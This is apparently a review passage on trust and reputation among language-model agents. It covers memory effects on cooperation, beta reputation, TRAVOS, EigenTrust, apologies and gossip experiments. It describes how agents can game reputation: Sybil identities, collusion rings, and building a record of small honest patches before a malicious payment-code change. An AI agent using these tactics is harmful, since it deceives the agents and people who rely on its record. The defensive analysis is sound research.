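Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that giving agents a longer record of past rounds often made cooperation worse. They had seven open models play copies of themselves in four repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. The agents could see the decisions from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. They knew that another round was very likely (99% in the main setting), and a game could last up to 500 rounds. The researchers ran each setting three times.

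A short history of past rounds raised cooperation in the trust game, from below 15% for every model with no history to between 29% and 98% with two rounds. As the history grew further, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, but the size of the fall varied widely. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92.1% with two rounds of history to 20.6% with 80 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B fell from 51.2% to 9.5%, while Mistral-7B fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

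Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the text or its content caused the fall in cooperation. They kept 80 rounds of history in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models, so length alone does not explain the fall. Agents that respond sensibly to a partner's record would also cooperate more in this test, since the invented record was much better than the real one.

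The trouble more likely arises because each agent judges the other partly by its cautious moves. One defection provokes another, and an agent with a long history continues to see both for many rounds. When an agent that saw two rounds played one that saw 80, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout. Written reasoning often lowered cooperation further. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 6.9% when it reasoned first, although this result comes from the game in which reasoning lowered that model's cooperation the most.

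These are measures of cooperation, so they may not apply to an agent that reviews patches. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can be quite sure what its partner will do and still defect, either to punish the partner or to take advantage of it. Testing more patches does not normally make the next one worse, so a coding agent can build up a long record of test results without starting a cycle of retaliation.

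### Transcripts, summaries, notes and scores

The layout of a record seems to matter less than its content. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They presented the same history as a table or as prose, with or without statistics such as each player's cooperation rate. The largest difference in cooperation between any two of the four layouts was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only the GPT-5.2 result was statistically significant. For comparison, rewriting GPT-5.2's description of its own character as a bulleted list with the same content changed cooperation by 75.2 points.

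All four layouts contained every round. The forms of memory that agents use in practice usually leave something out, and what they omit differs.

A full transcript preserves the order of events and the circumstances of each failure, so an agent can see that a partner's two runs of failures both involved dates. But the transcript gets longer with every job, and old failures stay in the model's context. An agent that keeps only the last few jobs forgets older ones abruptly. If a partner fails at random on one job in ten, a window of three jobs will contain no failures 73% of the time.

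The model that writes a running summary determines which details are kept. It might reduce nine successes and two failures to "usually reliable" or "made serious errors early on", and no later reader could recover the counts from either phrase. It may also omit the context that limited a lesson, as when Liang and colleagues' agents turned one user's request for speed into a general rule.

Some agents store separate notes and retrieve only those that resemble the current task. This selection can distort the success rate even if every note is accurate. Suppose an agent has 20 notes about a partner, two of which record failures, and a search for "errors in payment patches" returns four notes, including both failures. The beta rule gives 0.86 for the full record and 0.50 for the retrieved notes. A search for examples of good work would make the estimate too high.

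A numeric score takes up almost no space and cannot drift as a summary can. But a score of 0.77 does not show whether the failures were recent, what kind of work they involved or how many jobs the score is based on. Keeping the two counts separately for each kind of task would preserve some of this information. Even an accurate number does not guarantee a good decision. When Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities of a partner's possible states, the models stopped making some errors but started making others. All four forms of memory can contain false entries.

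### Losing trust faster than gaining it

Chen compares the slow recovery of trust in her game with a finding about people. In "Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy" (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He asked participants to rate how news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers, and they generally rated bad news as having a stronger effect than good news.

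Software designers have long used similar rules on purpose. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) uses a penalty factor of 2, so a seller's reputation falls twice as fast as it rises for transactions of the same value. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021), which concerns computers that control physical equipment, adds two forgetting factors to the beta rule. The factor for good behaviour is smaller, so good behaviour is forgotten sooner than bad. Trust does not have to change this way. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016) lists six patterns that Jonker and Treur distinguished, including trust that grows slowly and collapses quickly, trust that does the reverse, and trust that no experience can change.

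Under the ordinary beta rule, trust is easier to lose than to regain, even though the rule has no extra penalty for failure. After six successes in a row, the estimate is 0.875. One failure lowers it to 0.78, and it takes seven more successes to return to 0.875. An unbiased observer would therefore also be slow to regain trust in a partner that had looked reliable. To find out whether language models share the human tendency, an experimenter would have to compare how much they check a partner with how much checking the partner's record justifies. Chen's finding that trust recovers more slowly than it forms does not settle this, because it lacks that comparison.

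### Apologies and denials

A partner can also try to repair trust by what it says. In "Removing the Shadow of Suspicion" (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues had people assess a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. In one version the applicant had not known the rules well enough, a failure of competence. In the other the applicant had filed the return incorrectly on purpose, a failure of integrity. An apology restored more trust than a denial after the failure of competence, but less after the failure of integrity. The researchers explain this by suggesting that people see one lapse in skill as compatible with general ability but take one dishonest act as a sign of dishonest character, so apologizing for the act confirms that the person is dishonest.

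Coding agents can fail in competence or in integrity, but there appears to be no published experiment that compares these two kinds of failure between AI agents, or that compares apologies with denials.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) ran the closest study, *From Apology to Action*. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended and let each write an apology of up to 30 words. Each agent then saw the other's message and chose its next move. The table covers cases in which one agent defected while its partner cooperated, and the defector then apologised.

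| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Wronged partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that the model would cooperate, but its partners often defected anyway. This may reflect distrust, or the higher payoff from defecting against a player that is about to cooperate.

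Only Claude's results allow a useful comparison between apologising and staying silent. Claude's wronged partners cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% of the time without one. But the agents chose whether to apologise, so the apology may not have caused the difference. In some trials, both agents also saw what had happened one round earlier. In those trials, Claude apologised for its own defection about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, and 23% of the time if only Claude had. The earlier round could also have affected the partner's move directly. It cannot fully explain the difference, though, because partners also cooperated more after an apology in trials without any history.

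In another experiment, an apologising agent could take on part of its partner's penalty. When only one agent had defected, both agents cooperated after such an offer from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but not after one from Claude or Mistral.

An experimenter could test Kim and colleagues' result by attributing a failed patch to either ignorance or a false test report, then randomly assigning an apology or a denial. The experimenter would then count how often the trusting agent tests the next patch.

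### When the partner changes but its name does not

Jøsang and Ismail note that a dishonest trader can erase a bad record by taking a new name. AI agents also raise the reverse problem, because an operator can replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name and record.

Suppose a partner has 50 successes and two failures, so the trustor estimates its success rate at 0.94. An update then makes the partner succeed only 40% of the time. If the trustor sees every result and forgets nothing, its estimate stays above 6/7 for about ten more jobs, and about six of those fail. A forgetting factor would shorten the delay, but the trustor would also lose evidence during the long periods when the partner's behaviour doesn't change.

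If the trustor knows about the update, it can discount the old record once, when the update happens. Keeping a tenth of each count leaves five successes and 0.2 failures, for an estimate of 0.83. With the costs used earlier, that is low enough for the trustor to start checking again. It can stop after two successes, whereas it would need six if it had discarded the whole record. How much to keep depends on how often updates change the relevant ability. An update may also improve a partner, in which case its old failures become misleading.

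When a partner has only been idle, nothing suggests that it has become worse. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, shrinks both parameters of an idle agent's beta distribution by the same proportion. The agent's score stays the same but rests on less evidence, so the next few results will move it quickly. Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, fading old evidence would by itself pull the score back towards 0.5.

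Chu and Huang tested whether language models take account of such changes. In 74 of their scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two contributors, one of which might then be replaced. In 32 of these scenarios no test was worth its fee, but the seven models bought a total of 108 tests anyway. All but one tested the contributor that would stay the same, so the models seem to have recognised that evidence about the other might soon be out of date. However, their instructions included which contributor might be replaced, whereas a trustor whose partner changes without notice can learn of it only from the partner's later work.

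## Computing a reputation from other agents' reports

An agent that has rarely or never worked with a partner can ask other agents how their own dealings with it went. Their reports may be misleading, because these witnesses may have misjudged the partner's work, may have given it easier jobs, or may have a reason to lie, such as offering a competing service. The agent therefore has to decide how much weight to give each report.

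Suppose the coding agent has had four successes and one failure with a partner. The beta rule from the previous section gives 5/7, or about 0.71. A witness then reports 20 successes and no failures. If the agent counts those 20 as its own, the estimate rises to 25/27, or about 0.93. If it gives each one a tenth of that weight, the estimate is 7/9, or about 0.78. With the values used earlier (L = 10, c = 1, s = 3), relying on a partner is better than checking its work when the estimate is above 0.857. The agent would therefore stop checking if it gave the report full weight, but keep checking if it gave the report a tenth of the weight.

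### Pooling the counts

Jøsang and Ismail designed the beta reputation system mainly for online markets. A central server collects a report from each party after a deal and adds up each trader's successes and failures. It then applies the beta rule to the totals and publishes the result.

Simply adding reports together assumes that each one contains new evidence. If two witnesses heard about the same ten successes from a third, adding their reports counts those successes twice, or three times if the third also reports.

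The server can give less weight to witnesses that have a poor reputation themselves. Suppose the witness's own record has R successes and F failures, and it reports r successes and f failures for the partner. The server then counts:

successes = 2Rr / [(F + 2)(r + f + 2) + 2R]

The formula for failures is the same, with f in place of r in the numerator. If the witness has eight successes and no failures, its report of 20 successes counts as 5.3, and the coding agent's estimate becomes 0.84. If the witness has three successes and three failures, the same report counts as about one success, and if it has no record, the report has no effect on the estimate.

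This discount assumes that an agent that performs well in its own transactions also reports honestly on others, which may not be true. An agent that writes excellent code can still give a rival an undeserved bad report.

### Judging witnesses by their past reports

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, judge witnesses by whether their earlier reports turned out to be right. Their method has four steps:

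1. The trustor computes an estimate from its own dealings, and the probability that the partner's true reliability is within a chosen margin of it. With four successes, one failure and a margin of 0.1, that probability is about 43%. The trustor asks witnesses only if the probability is below a minimum it has set.
2. It sorts each report into a band according to the reliability the report implies, such as 0 to 0.2 or 0.8 to 1. The report of 20 successes implies 21/22, or about 0.95, so it belongs in the top band.
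3. It looks back at every partner for which this witness gave a report in the same band, and counts how its own later dealings with those partners went. From these counts it computes the probability that partners so described really do have a reliability in that band. This is the witness's accuracy.
4. It moves the average and the standard deviation of the report towards those of a report that contains no information. The lower the witness's accuracy, the further it moves them. It then converts the result back into successes and failures and adds them to its own.

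With five bands, the method would treat the report of 20 successes as follows:

| Trustor's dealings after similar reports from this witness | Accuracy | Successes counted | Failures counted | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.71 |
| 9 successes, 1 failure | 0.68 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 20 successes, no failures | 0.99 | 19.5 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

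An unknown witness barely changes the estimate, so the agent keeps checking. Only the witness with the long, accurate record persuades it to stop.

The fourth step also limits the influence of witnesses that exaggerate their experience. Teacy and colleagues give an example in which a partner has an estimated reliability of 0.66, based on about 800 dealings. If a witness claims about 10,000 dealings, half of them successful, simply adding its counts to the existing ones lowers the estimate to 0.51. Their method shrinks large counts the most, unless the witness's accuracy is very close to 1.

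An honest witness can still be a poor guide, because a partner may work harder for an important client than for others. The method compares witnesses' reports with the trustor's own later experience, so it discounts the important client's praise whether or not the client lied. It needs a history of reports to do this, and it assumes that partners do not change over time.

### Weighting every witness by its own reputation

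Sometimes neither an agent nor anyone it knows has dealt with a potential partner. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) addressed this problem for file-sharing networks, where users download files from one another's computers and some of the files are fakes. EigenTrust gives each participant a single score that applies across the whole network. A participant's score is high if other participants with high scores rate that participant well.

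The definition sounds circular, but repeated calculation resolves it. Each agent i first subtracts its bad dealings with agent j from its good ones. It replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total, so that its ratings of all the others add up to 1. The result, cᵢⱼ, is the share of i's trust that goes to j. An agent with no positive ratings to give assigns its trust to a few pre-trusted agents, such as those run by the network's founders. The algorithm then repeats this step until the scores stop changing:

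new score of j = (1 − a) × (sum over all i of cᵢⱼ × old score of i) + a × pⱼ

Here pⱼ is j's share of the pre-trust and a is a constant between 0 and 1.

In an example with three agents, A, B and C, only A is pre-trusted and a = 0.2. A has a balance of 6 good dealings with B and 2 with C, so it gives them 0.75 and 0.25 of its trust. B has a balance of 4 with A and −3 with C, so it gives all its trust to A. C has equal balances with A and B, so it gives each 0.5. All the trust starts with A.

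| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After one round | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Final scores | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

In the first round, A passes 80% of its trust to B and C in proportion to its ratings, and 0.2 returns to A because it is pre-trusted. In the second round, A receives 0.8 × (0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20) + 0.2 = 0.76. The scores swing at first because A and B pass most of the trust back and forth, but the scores settle after about a dozen rounds. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulated network of 1,000 participants, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

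The final scores rank the agents but are not probabilities. B's score of 0.36 is its share of all the trust in the network, and it would fall if more good agents joined. A trustor therefore cannot compare this score with the 0.857 threshold to decide whether to check B's work. The normalisation also loses information, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. B gives C, which has repeatedly let it down, the same zero it would give a stranger.

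Like the discount in the beta system, EigenTrust assumes that agents that provide good files also give honest ratings. Participants have a reason to falsify their own scores, so several other participants compute each score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues estimate that a group with more than 40% of the network could influence these votes.

### Comparing the methods

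Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta system that ignores reports far from the average. In their simulation, a consumer estimated the reliability of 101 providers using only the reports of 20 witnesses. Some witnesses were accurate, some made random errors, and some lied by reporting the opposite of what they had seen, so that a provider with a reliability of 0.9 appeared to have a reliability of 0.1.

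When some or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the beta system. It improved as the consumer gained experience of each witness, while the beta system did not, because it does not learn about individual witnesses. The beta system was slightly more accurate when every witness made random errors and the consumer had fewer than ten past dealings with each, probably because the errors cancelled out. When all 20 witnesses lied, both methods did worse than a consumer that assumed 0.5 for every provider.

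Asking witnesses can also make a trustor less accurate. When half the witnesses lied and consumers had only ten past dealings with each, a consumer that combined witness reports with its own experience did worse for a time than one that used only its own experience. This did not happen with 20 past dealings.

These results are hard to compare with those for EigenTrust, because Teacy and colleagues measured errors in estimated reliability and Kamvar and colleagues counted fake downloads. *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed* (2005) describes a shared task for such comparisons. Agents value paintings for clients and can ask one another for opinions to make their valuations more accurate. Researchers can enter their agents in a competition or run controlled experiments with the same software.

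Even on a shared task, the ranking of methods depends on who takes part. If most entrants give poor opinions, an agent that ignores everyone will do well, and a sophisticated method for weighing witnesses will have little useful information. The TRAVOS comparison showed this on a small scale, since the better method changed with the mix of witnesses. Someone choosing a method for a team of agents would need to test it with the kinds of witness the team is likely to have, including some that try to defeat the method.

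### Abandoning a bad name

An agent with two successes and eight failures has a beta score of 0.25. If it registers under a new name, its score rises to 0.5. Any system that scores unknown agents above those with poor records rewards agents for changing names in this way.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, analyse the usual defence of treating newcomers badly until they earn a good record. In their model, randomly matched players play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

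Cooperation survives if newcomers must cooperate with established players who sometimes defect against them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must defect in about 58% of these meetings to deter players from defecting and returning under a new name. The average payoff then falls by about 5%, because established players treat honest newcomers as possible cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Welcoming newcomers and punishing everybody after any defection would work only if players made no mistakes, because otherwise somebody defects by accident in almost every round.

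A coding agent could simply test newcomers' patches until they build a reputation. A newcomer with a score of 0.5 loses little from this, because the coding agent should test patches from anyone with that score anyway. EigenTrust treats newcomers more harshly by giving them a score of zero. Nobody would then choose them, so Kamvar and colleagues reserved 10% of downloads for participants with a score of zero.

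An entry fee also deters participants from changing names, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter the rich may keep the poor out. They prefer an intermediary that issues each participant a single permanent pseudonym for a given community. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the name without learning who holds it. The community still has to trust the intermediary to issue each participant only one name. It also has to decide how many activities the name covers, since wider coverage makes the holder more accountable but less anonymous.

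### Inventing witnesses

A dishonest agent can also report under many identities at once. If it creates 100 identities and each reports 20 successes, plain pooling raises the coding agent's estimate from 0.71 to 0.999. TRAVOS with five bands would raise it only to 0.74, because none of the 100 witnesses has a history. An attacker could overcome this defence by first having its identities report accurately on other partners, which takes time but little else.

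Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argues that a large network cannot prevent false identities without a central authority. Even if each identity must prove that it is separate by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 50 puzzles and pass as 50 participants. The network must also test everyone at the same moment, or the attacker can use the same computer for one identity after another.

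Asking established members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker that gets five identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number more. If 100 honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the computing power for only one identity can present a different identity to each group of five and get all 20 accepted.

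The remaining option is certification by a trusted authority, which *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes as the most commonly cited solution. The survey notes that someone must ensure each participant gets only one certificate, in practice through a manual or in-person check. This can be expensive and slow, and the authority must also find and cancel stolen certificates. Kamvar and colleagues suggested a cheaper barrier, a test that people can pass and computers cannot, but it would be useless in a network whose honest members are programs.

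Certificates also cannot make witnesses independent. An operator might openly run 100 copies of the same model, each with a valid certificate. If the model overlooks a certain kind of bug, all 100 copies may praise the same faulty patch, and a system that adds up their reports will count one opinion 100 times.

### Mutual praise

Agents with genuine identities can still inflate one another's scores. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. Discounting each report by the witness's reputation would not have helped much, because the two men's praise for each other also raised their standing as witnesses.

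EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents are a defence against rings of agents that give all their trust to one another. In every round, a fraction *a* of all trust returns to the pre-trusted agents. Suppose every honest agent gives 5% of its trust to a ring. If *a* = 0, trust flows into the ring and never leaves, so the ring eventually holds all of it. The ring ends up with about 17% of all trust if *a* = 0.2, and just under 5% if *a* = 0.5.

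The drawback of a larger a is that the scores depend more on whom the designers chose to trust at the start and less on what agents have experienced since. The defence also fails if a pre-trusted agent joins the ring. Kamvar and colleagues therefore suggest choosing very few such agents, but each one then has more influence.

In simulations where 40% of participants were malicious and colluded in a simple ring, about 87% of downloads were fake without a reputation system and about 10% with EigenTrust. In a similar test without collusion, most of the fakes that still got through were attributed to honest participants who shared bad files by mistake.

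A ring did more damage when some members supplied only good files and gave all their trust to others that supplied only fakes. For 500 good files, this ring got about 5,000 fakes downloaded, compared with about 2,500 when each member mixed good files with fakes. The suppliers of good files never cheated anyone directly, so no honest participant had a reason to rate them badly. A system could catch them by judging their reports separately from their files, as TRAVOS does, but it would need enough later dealings with the partners they recommended.

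### Retaliation against honest critics

A witness may stay silent about bad work because it fears a bad rating in return. Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite a finding by Paul Resnick and colleagues that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated. This suggests that traders returned both favours and insults. Friedman and Resnick add that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trader deserved it. They also mention a buyer who, after a mishap, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to post a negative comment.

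A reputation score will be too high if agents report successes more often than failures. A partner that succeeds in 80 of 100 jobs should have a beta score of about 0.79. If agents report all the successes but only a quarter of the failures, its score is 81/87, or about 0.93. More reports collected the same way will not correct this error, although they will make the score look more certain.

One defence is to publish both parties' ratings at the same moment, so that neither can respond to the other. The registry then has to hold reports back, and other agents may hire a bad partner in the meantime. Hiding the critic's name also prevents retaliation, but TRAVOS has to identify a witness to judge its reliability. A coding agent can also attach the failing test to its report, an option eBay users lacked. Other agents can then run the test themselves instead of taking its word, though each has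 to spend computing time on it.

EigenTrust replaces negative balances with zero, which weakens retaliation as a side effect. An agent that retaliates against a critic can withdraw the trust it gave the critic, but it cannot lower the critic's score below what the critic gets from all the other agents.

### Good conduct before a large betrayal

The sellers of the fake painting also used small honest sales to prepare for a large fraud. An agent could do the same by writing 50 correct patches for help pages and then inserting a malicious change into the payment code. Just before that change, its beta score would be 51/52, or about 0.98.

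Giving small jobs a low weight, as in the previous section, helps against this. If a help-page patch counts for 0.02 of a payment patch, 50 of them count as one success and the score is 2/3, low enough that the coding agent would test the payment patch. But an honest agent that has done only small jobs gets the same low score, and it may struggle to win the larger jobs that would raise its score. Weighting by value also makes false reports more powerful, because two colluding agents can invent one expensive deal more easily than 50 small ones.

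Cheating at random in a small share of deals is harder to detect. In EigenTrust simulations where about a quarter of participants were malicious, they did the most harm when they supplied good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust does not address the threat of a participant that sends a virus once in every 100 requests.

If a participant really is reliable 99% of the time, changing how reports are averaged can do little to prevent misplaced trust in it. The trustor needs to consider the harm from the other 1%. If a bad file costs 1,000 instead of 10, relying on this participant has an expected cost of 10, while checking every file costs 1.03. The trustor should therefore check every file, even though the participant's score is accurate.

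### What a single score hides

A partner may be good at one kind of work and poor at another. Suppose it has written 90 documentation patches, all correct, and ten payment patches, five of them correct. Its pooled score is 96/102, or about 0.94, so the coding agent would merge the next payment patch without a test. With separate scores of 0.99 for documentation and 0.50 for payment code, the agent would test the patch. With L = 10, the expected loss on that patch is 5 if the agent relies on the pooled score, compared with 2.5 if it checks.

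Teacy and colleagues recommend assessing a partner separately for each kind of obligation. Each score then rests on less evidence, and somebody has to decide which obligations are similar. If the categories are too narrow, most will contain no evidence about a given partner.

A network-wide score can also conflict with a trustor's own experience. Kamvar and colleagues allow each participant to combine the two:

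personal score = d × network score + (1 − d) × own rating

If d = 0.5 and a partner has always failed the trustor, the partner's personal score is half its network score. The trustor can then avoid that partner even if it serves everyone else well.

Trustors also differ in how much they would lose from a mistake. Suppose a registry labels agents "trusted" if their reliability is at least 0.9. A trustor that would lose 100 from a mistake should still check an agent that is right 90% of the time. If it follows the label instead, it loses on average 8.7 more per job than if it checked. A trustor that would lose only 4 should rely on an unlabelled agent that is right 70% of the time, because its expected loss is 1.2 if it relies and 1.9 if it checks, but the missing label may lead it to check. No single cut-off would suit both trustors, but a registry that published the counts for each kind of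 task would let each apply its own.

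## How language-model agents use reputation and gossip

A published record of an agent's past conduct is useful only if other agents act on it. Researchers often study this with the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. Players keep changing partners, so the recipient can never repay the donor. A selfish donor may still help if later donors favour players known to have helped others. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity.

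### Image scoring and its flaw

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple way of keeping track in their 1998 paper "Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring". A player's image score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and donors help only recipients with a high enough score. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the condition under which this strategy withstands players that never help:

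qb > c

Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. A player that refuses to help keeps the c units it would have given up, but the next donor turns it away with probability q, so it loses qb on average, where b is the benefit of being helped. If a donor gives up 1 unit to provide a benefit of 3, refusing loses more than it saves only when donors know the score more than a third of the time.

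Image scoring penalises an agent as much for refusing to help a cheat as for refusing to help a generous colleague. Suppose several coding agents review one another's patches, and one asks for reviews but never writes any. An agent that refuses to review the cheat's patch helps the group discourage cheating, but its image score still falls, so it does better to help everyone. Vallinder and Hughes explain that agents who help indiscriminately earn as much as careful ones while no cheats are present. Indiscriminate helpers can therefore become common, and cheats can then return and exploit them.

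The remedy is to consider the recipient's standing as well as the donor's action. The table compares image scoring with three rules that do this. All four treat helping a good recipient as good and refusing to help one as bad, but they differ on how to judge actions towards bad recipients. The last column comes from a simulation in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). The simulation's 100 players tended to copy successful strategies and shared the same opinion of each player, and b was five times c.

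| Rule | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Shunning does worst because any donor that meets a bad recipient becomes bad too, whether or not it helps. Stern judging does best here, but it depends on everyone agreeing about who is good. When players held private opinions, cooperation under a rule close to stern judging fell almost to zero. If A thinks B is bad and refuses to help, an observer that thinks B is good will decide that A is bad, so one disagreement leads to more. Image scoring ignores the recipient's standing, and a rule close to it produced moderate cooperation in both settings. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) also found that cooperation depends on how far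 agents' opinions spread, although those agents were programs trained by reward, not language models.

### How language models judge donors

Pires and colleagues gave 21 language models a total of 43,200 short cases in which one person helped or refused to help another, and asked whether the donor was good or bad. The prompts included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient but left the model free to ignore it. All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing to help them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, but they disagreed about refusing them, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

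Nearly all the models also judged the same act differently depending on the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and even more on the setting. A reputation built from such judgements would partly reflect an agent's name. When the researchers told a few of the models in the prompt that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all of those models moved towards image scoring. When everyone in the simulation shared the same opinions, that rule produced less cooperation than simple standing.

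More recent models also have difficulty with justified refusals. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-player game. When exactly one co-player was bad, the models only occasionally allowed a good player to defect. In theory, a population that relied on these judgements would be vulnerable to free riders.

### Cooperation across generations of agents

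Vallinder and Hughes had 12 copies of a model play a donation game for 12 rounds, starting with 10 units each. Donors could give away any part of their units, and recipients received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. A donor saw what share the recipient had given in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

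After each game, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. The researchers repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each model. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer on average over the generations, while those running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. The Claude agents improved in only three of their five runs. In those three, first-generation donations averaged 50% to 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation develops only if the first generation is generous enough, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

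The agents were told to maximise their own units and which records they would see, but they were not told to reward generosity. Claude's agents still chose to make their donations depend on those records. However, cooperation may have grown because newcomers copied generous survivors, rather than because of reputation. A comparison without any records would separate the two explanations. The closest test cut the record from three rounds to one, which weakened the growth in cooperation among Claude's agents.

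Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the longer record may have helped by allowing more complex norms. One of Claude's tenth-generation strategies is evidence against this. Unless the recipient had given very little, the agent donated 19% plus a weighted average of three earlier donations. The recipient's own donation had 76% of the weight, its partner's had 19%, and the donation before that had 5%. If the recipient gave 40% and the earliest donation was 50%, the agent gives the recipient 67% when the recipient's partner had been generous (80%), but only 54% when the partner had been stingy (10%). Simple standing would be more forgiving towards a recipient that had held back from a stingy partner. This strategy penalises that recipient further, which repeats the flaw in image scoring and makes it worse.

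The records in this game were accurate because the software produced them. They showed what a recipient had done in one round, but the experiment did not measure how well that predicted its next donation.

### A reputation system for generative agents

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had agents write the reputations themselves. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, or made investments based on a partner's promised split. Half had altruistic characters and half had self-interested ones. After each encounter, an agent described and scored its partner's reputation and its own, decided whether to keep the partner for future rounds, and could gossip about the partner to another agent.

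The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Without reputation or gossip, even most of the altruistic characters must have stopped cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, since they made up half the group. Adding gossip to reputation raised cooperation by only two to four percentage points. In the energy game, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so agents heard little about whom to avoid.

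It is hard to tell whether reputation itself caused the reputation system's large effect. The prompts required agents to rate one another on trustworthiness, competence and "pro-sociality", defined as an inclination to help and cooperate. Agents also had to rate themselves on these traits after every encounter. A model that has just described itself as cooperative may cooperate to stay consistent with that description, whether or not anyone else will see it. An experimenter could test this by keeping all the prompts the same and secretly shuffling the partners' reputations. If cooperation stayed near 93%, the prompts would be the cause.

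Ren and colleagues also report that agents with better reputations cooperated more, with a strong correlation in all three games. But agents wrote the reputations after seeing the behaviour, so the correlation mainly shows that the ratings matched what agents had already done. To find out whether reputation predicts reliability, one would compare an agent's rating with how it later treated partners it had never met.

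### Gossip among self-interested agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents respond to the consequences of a reputation. The agents were all told to pursue their own long-term gain in a donation game where no pair met twice. After each round, the recipient could publish a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. For comparison, the same agents also played without gossip. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

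| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

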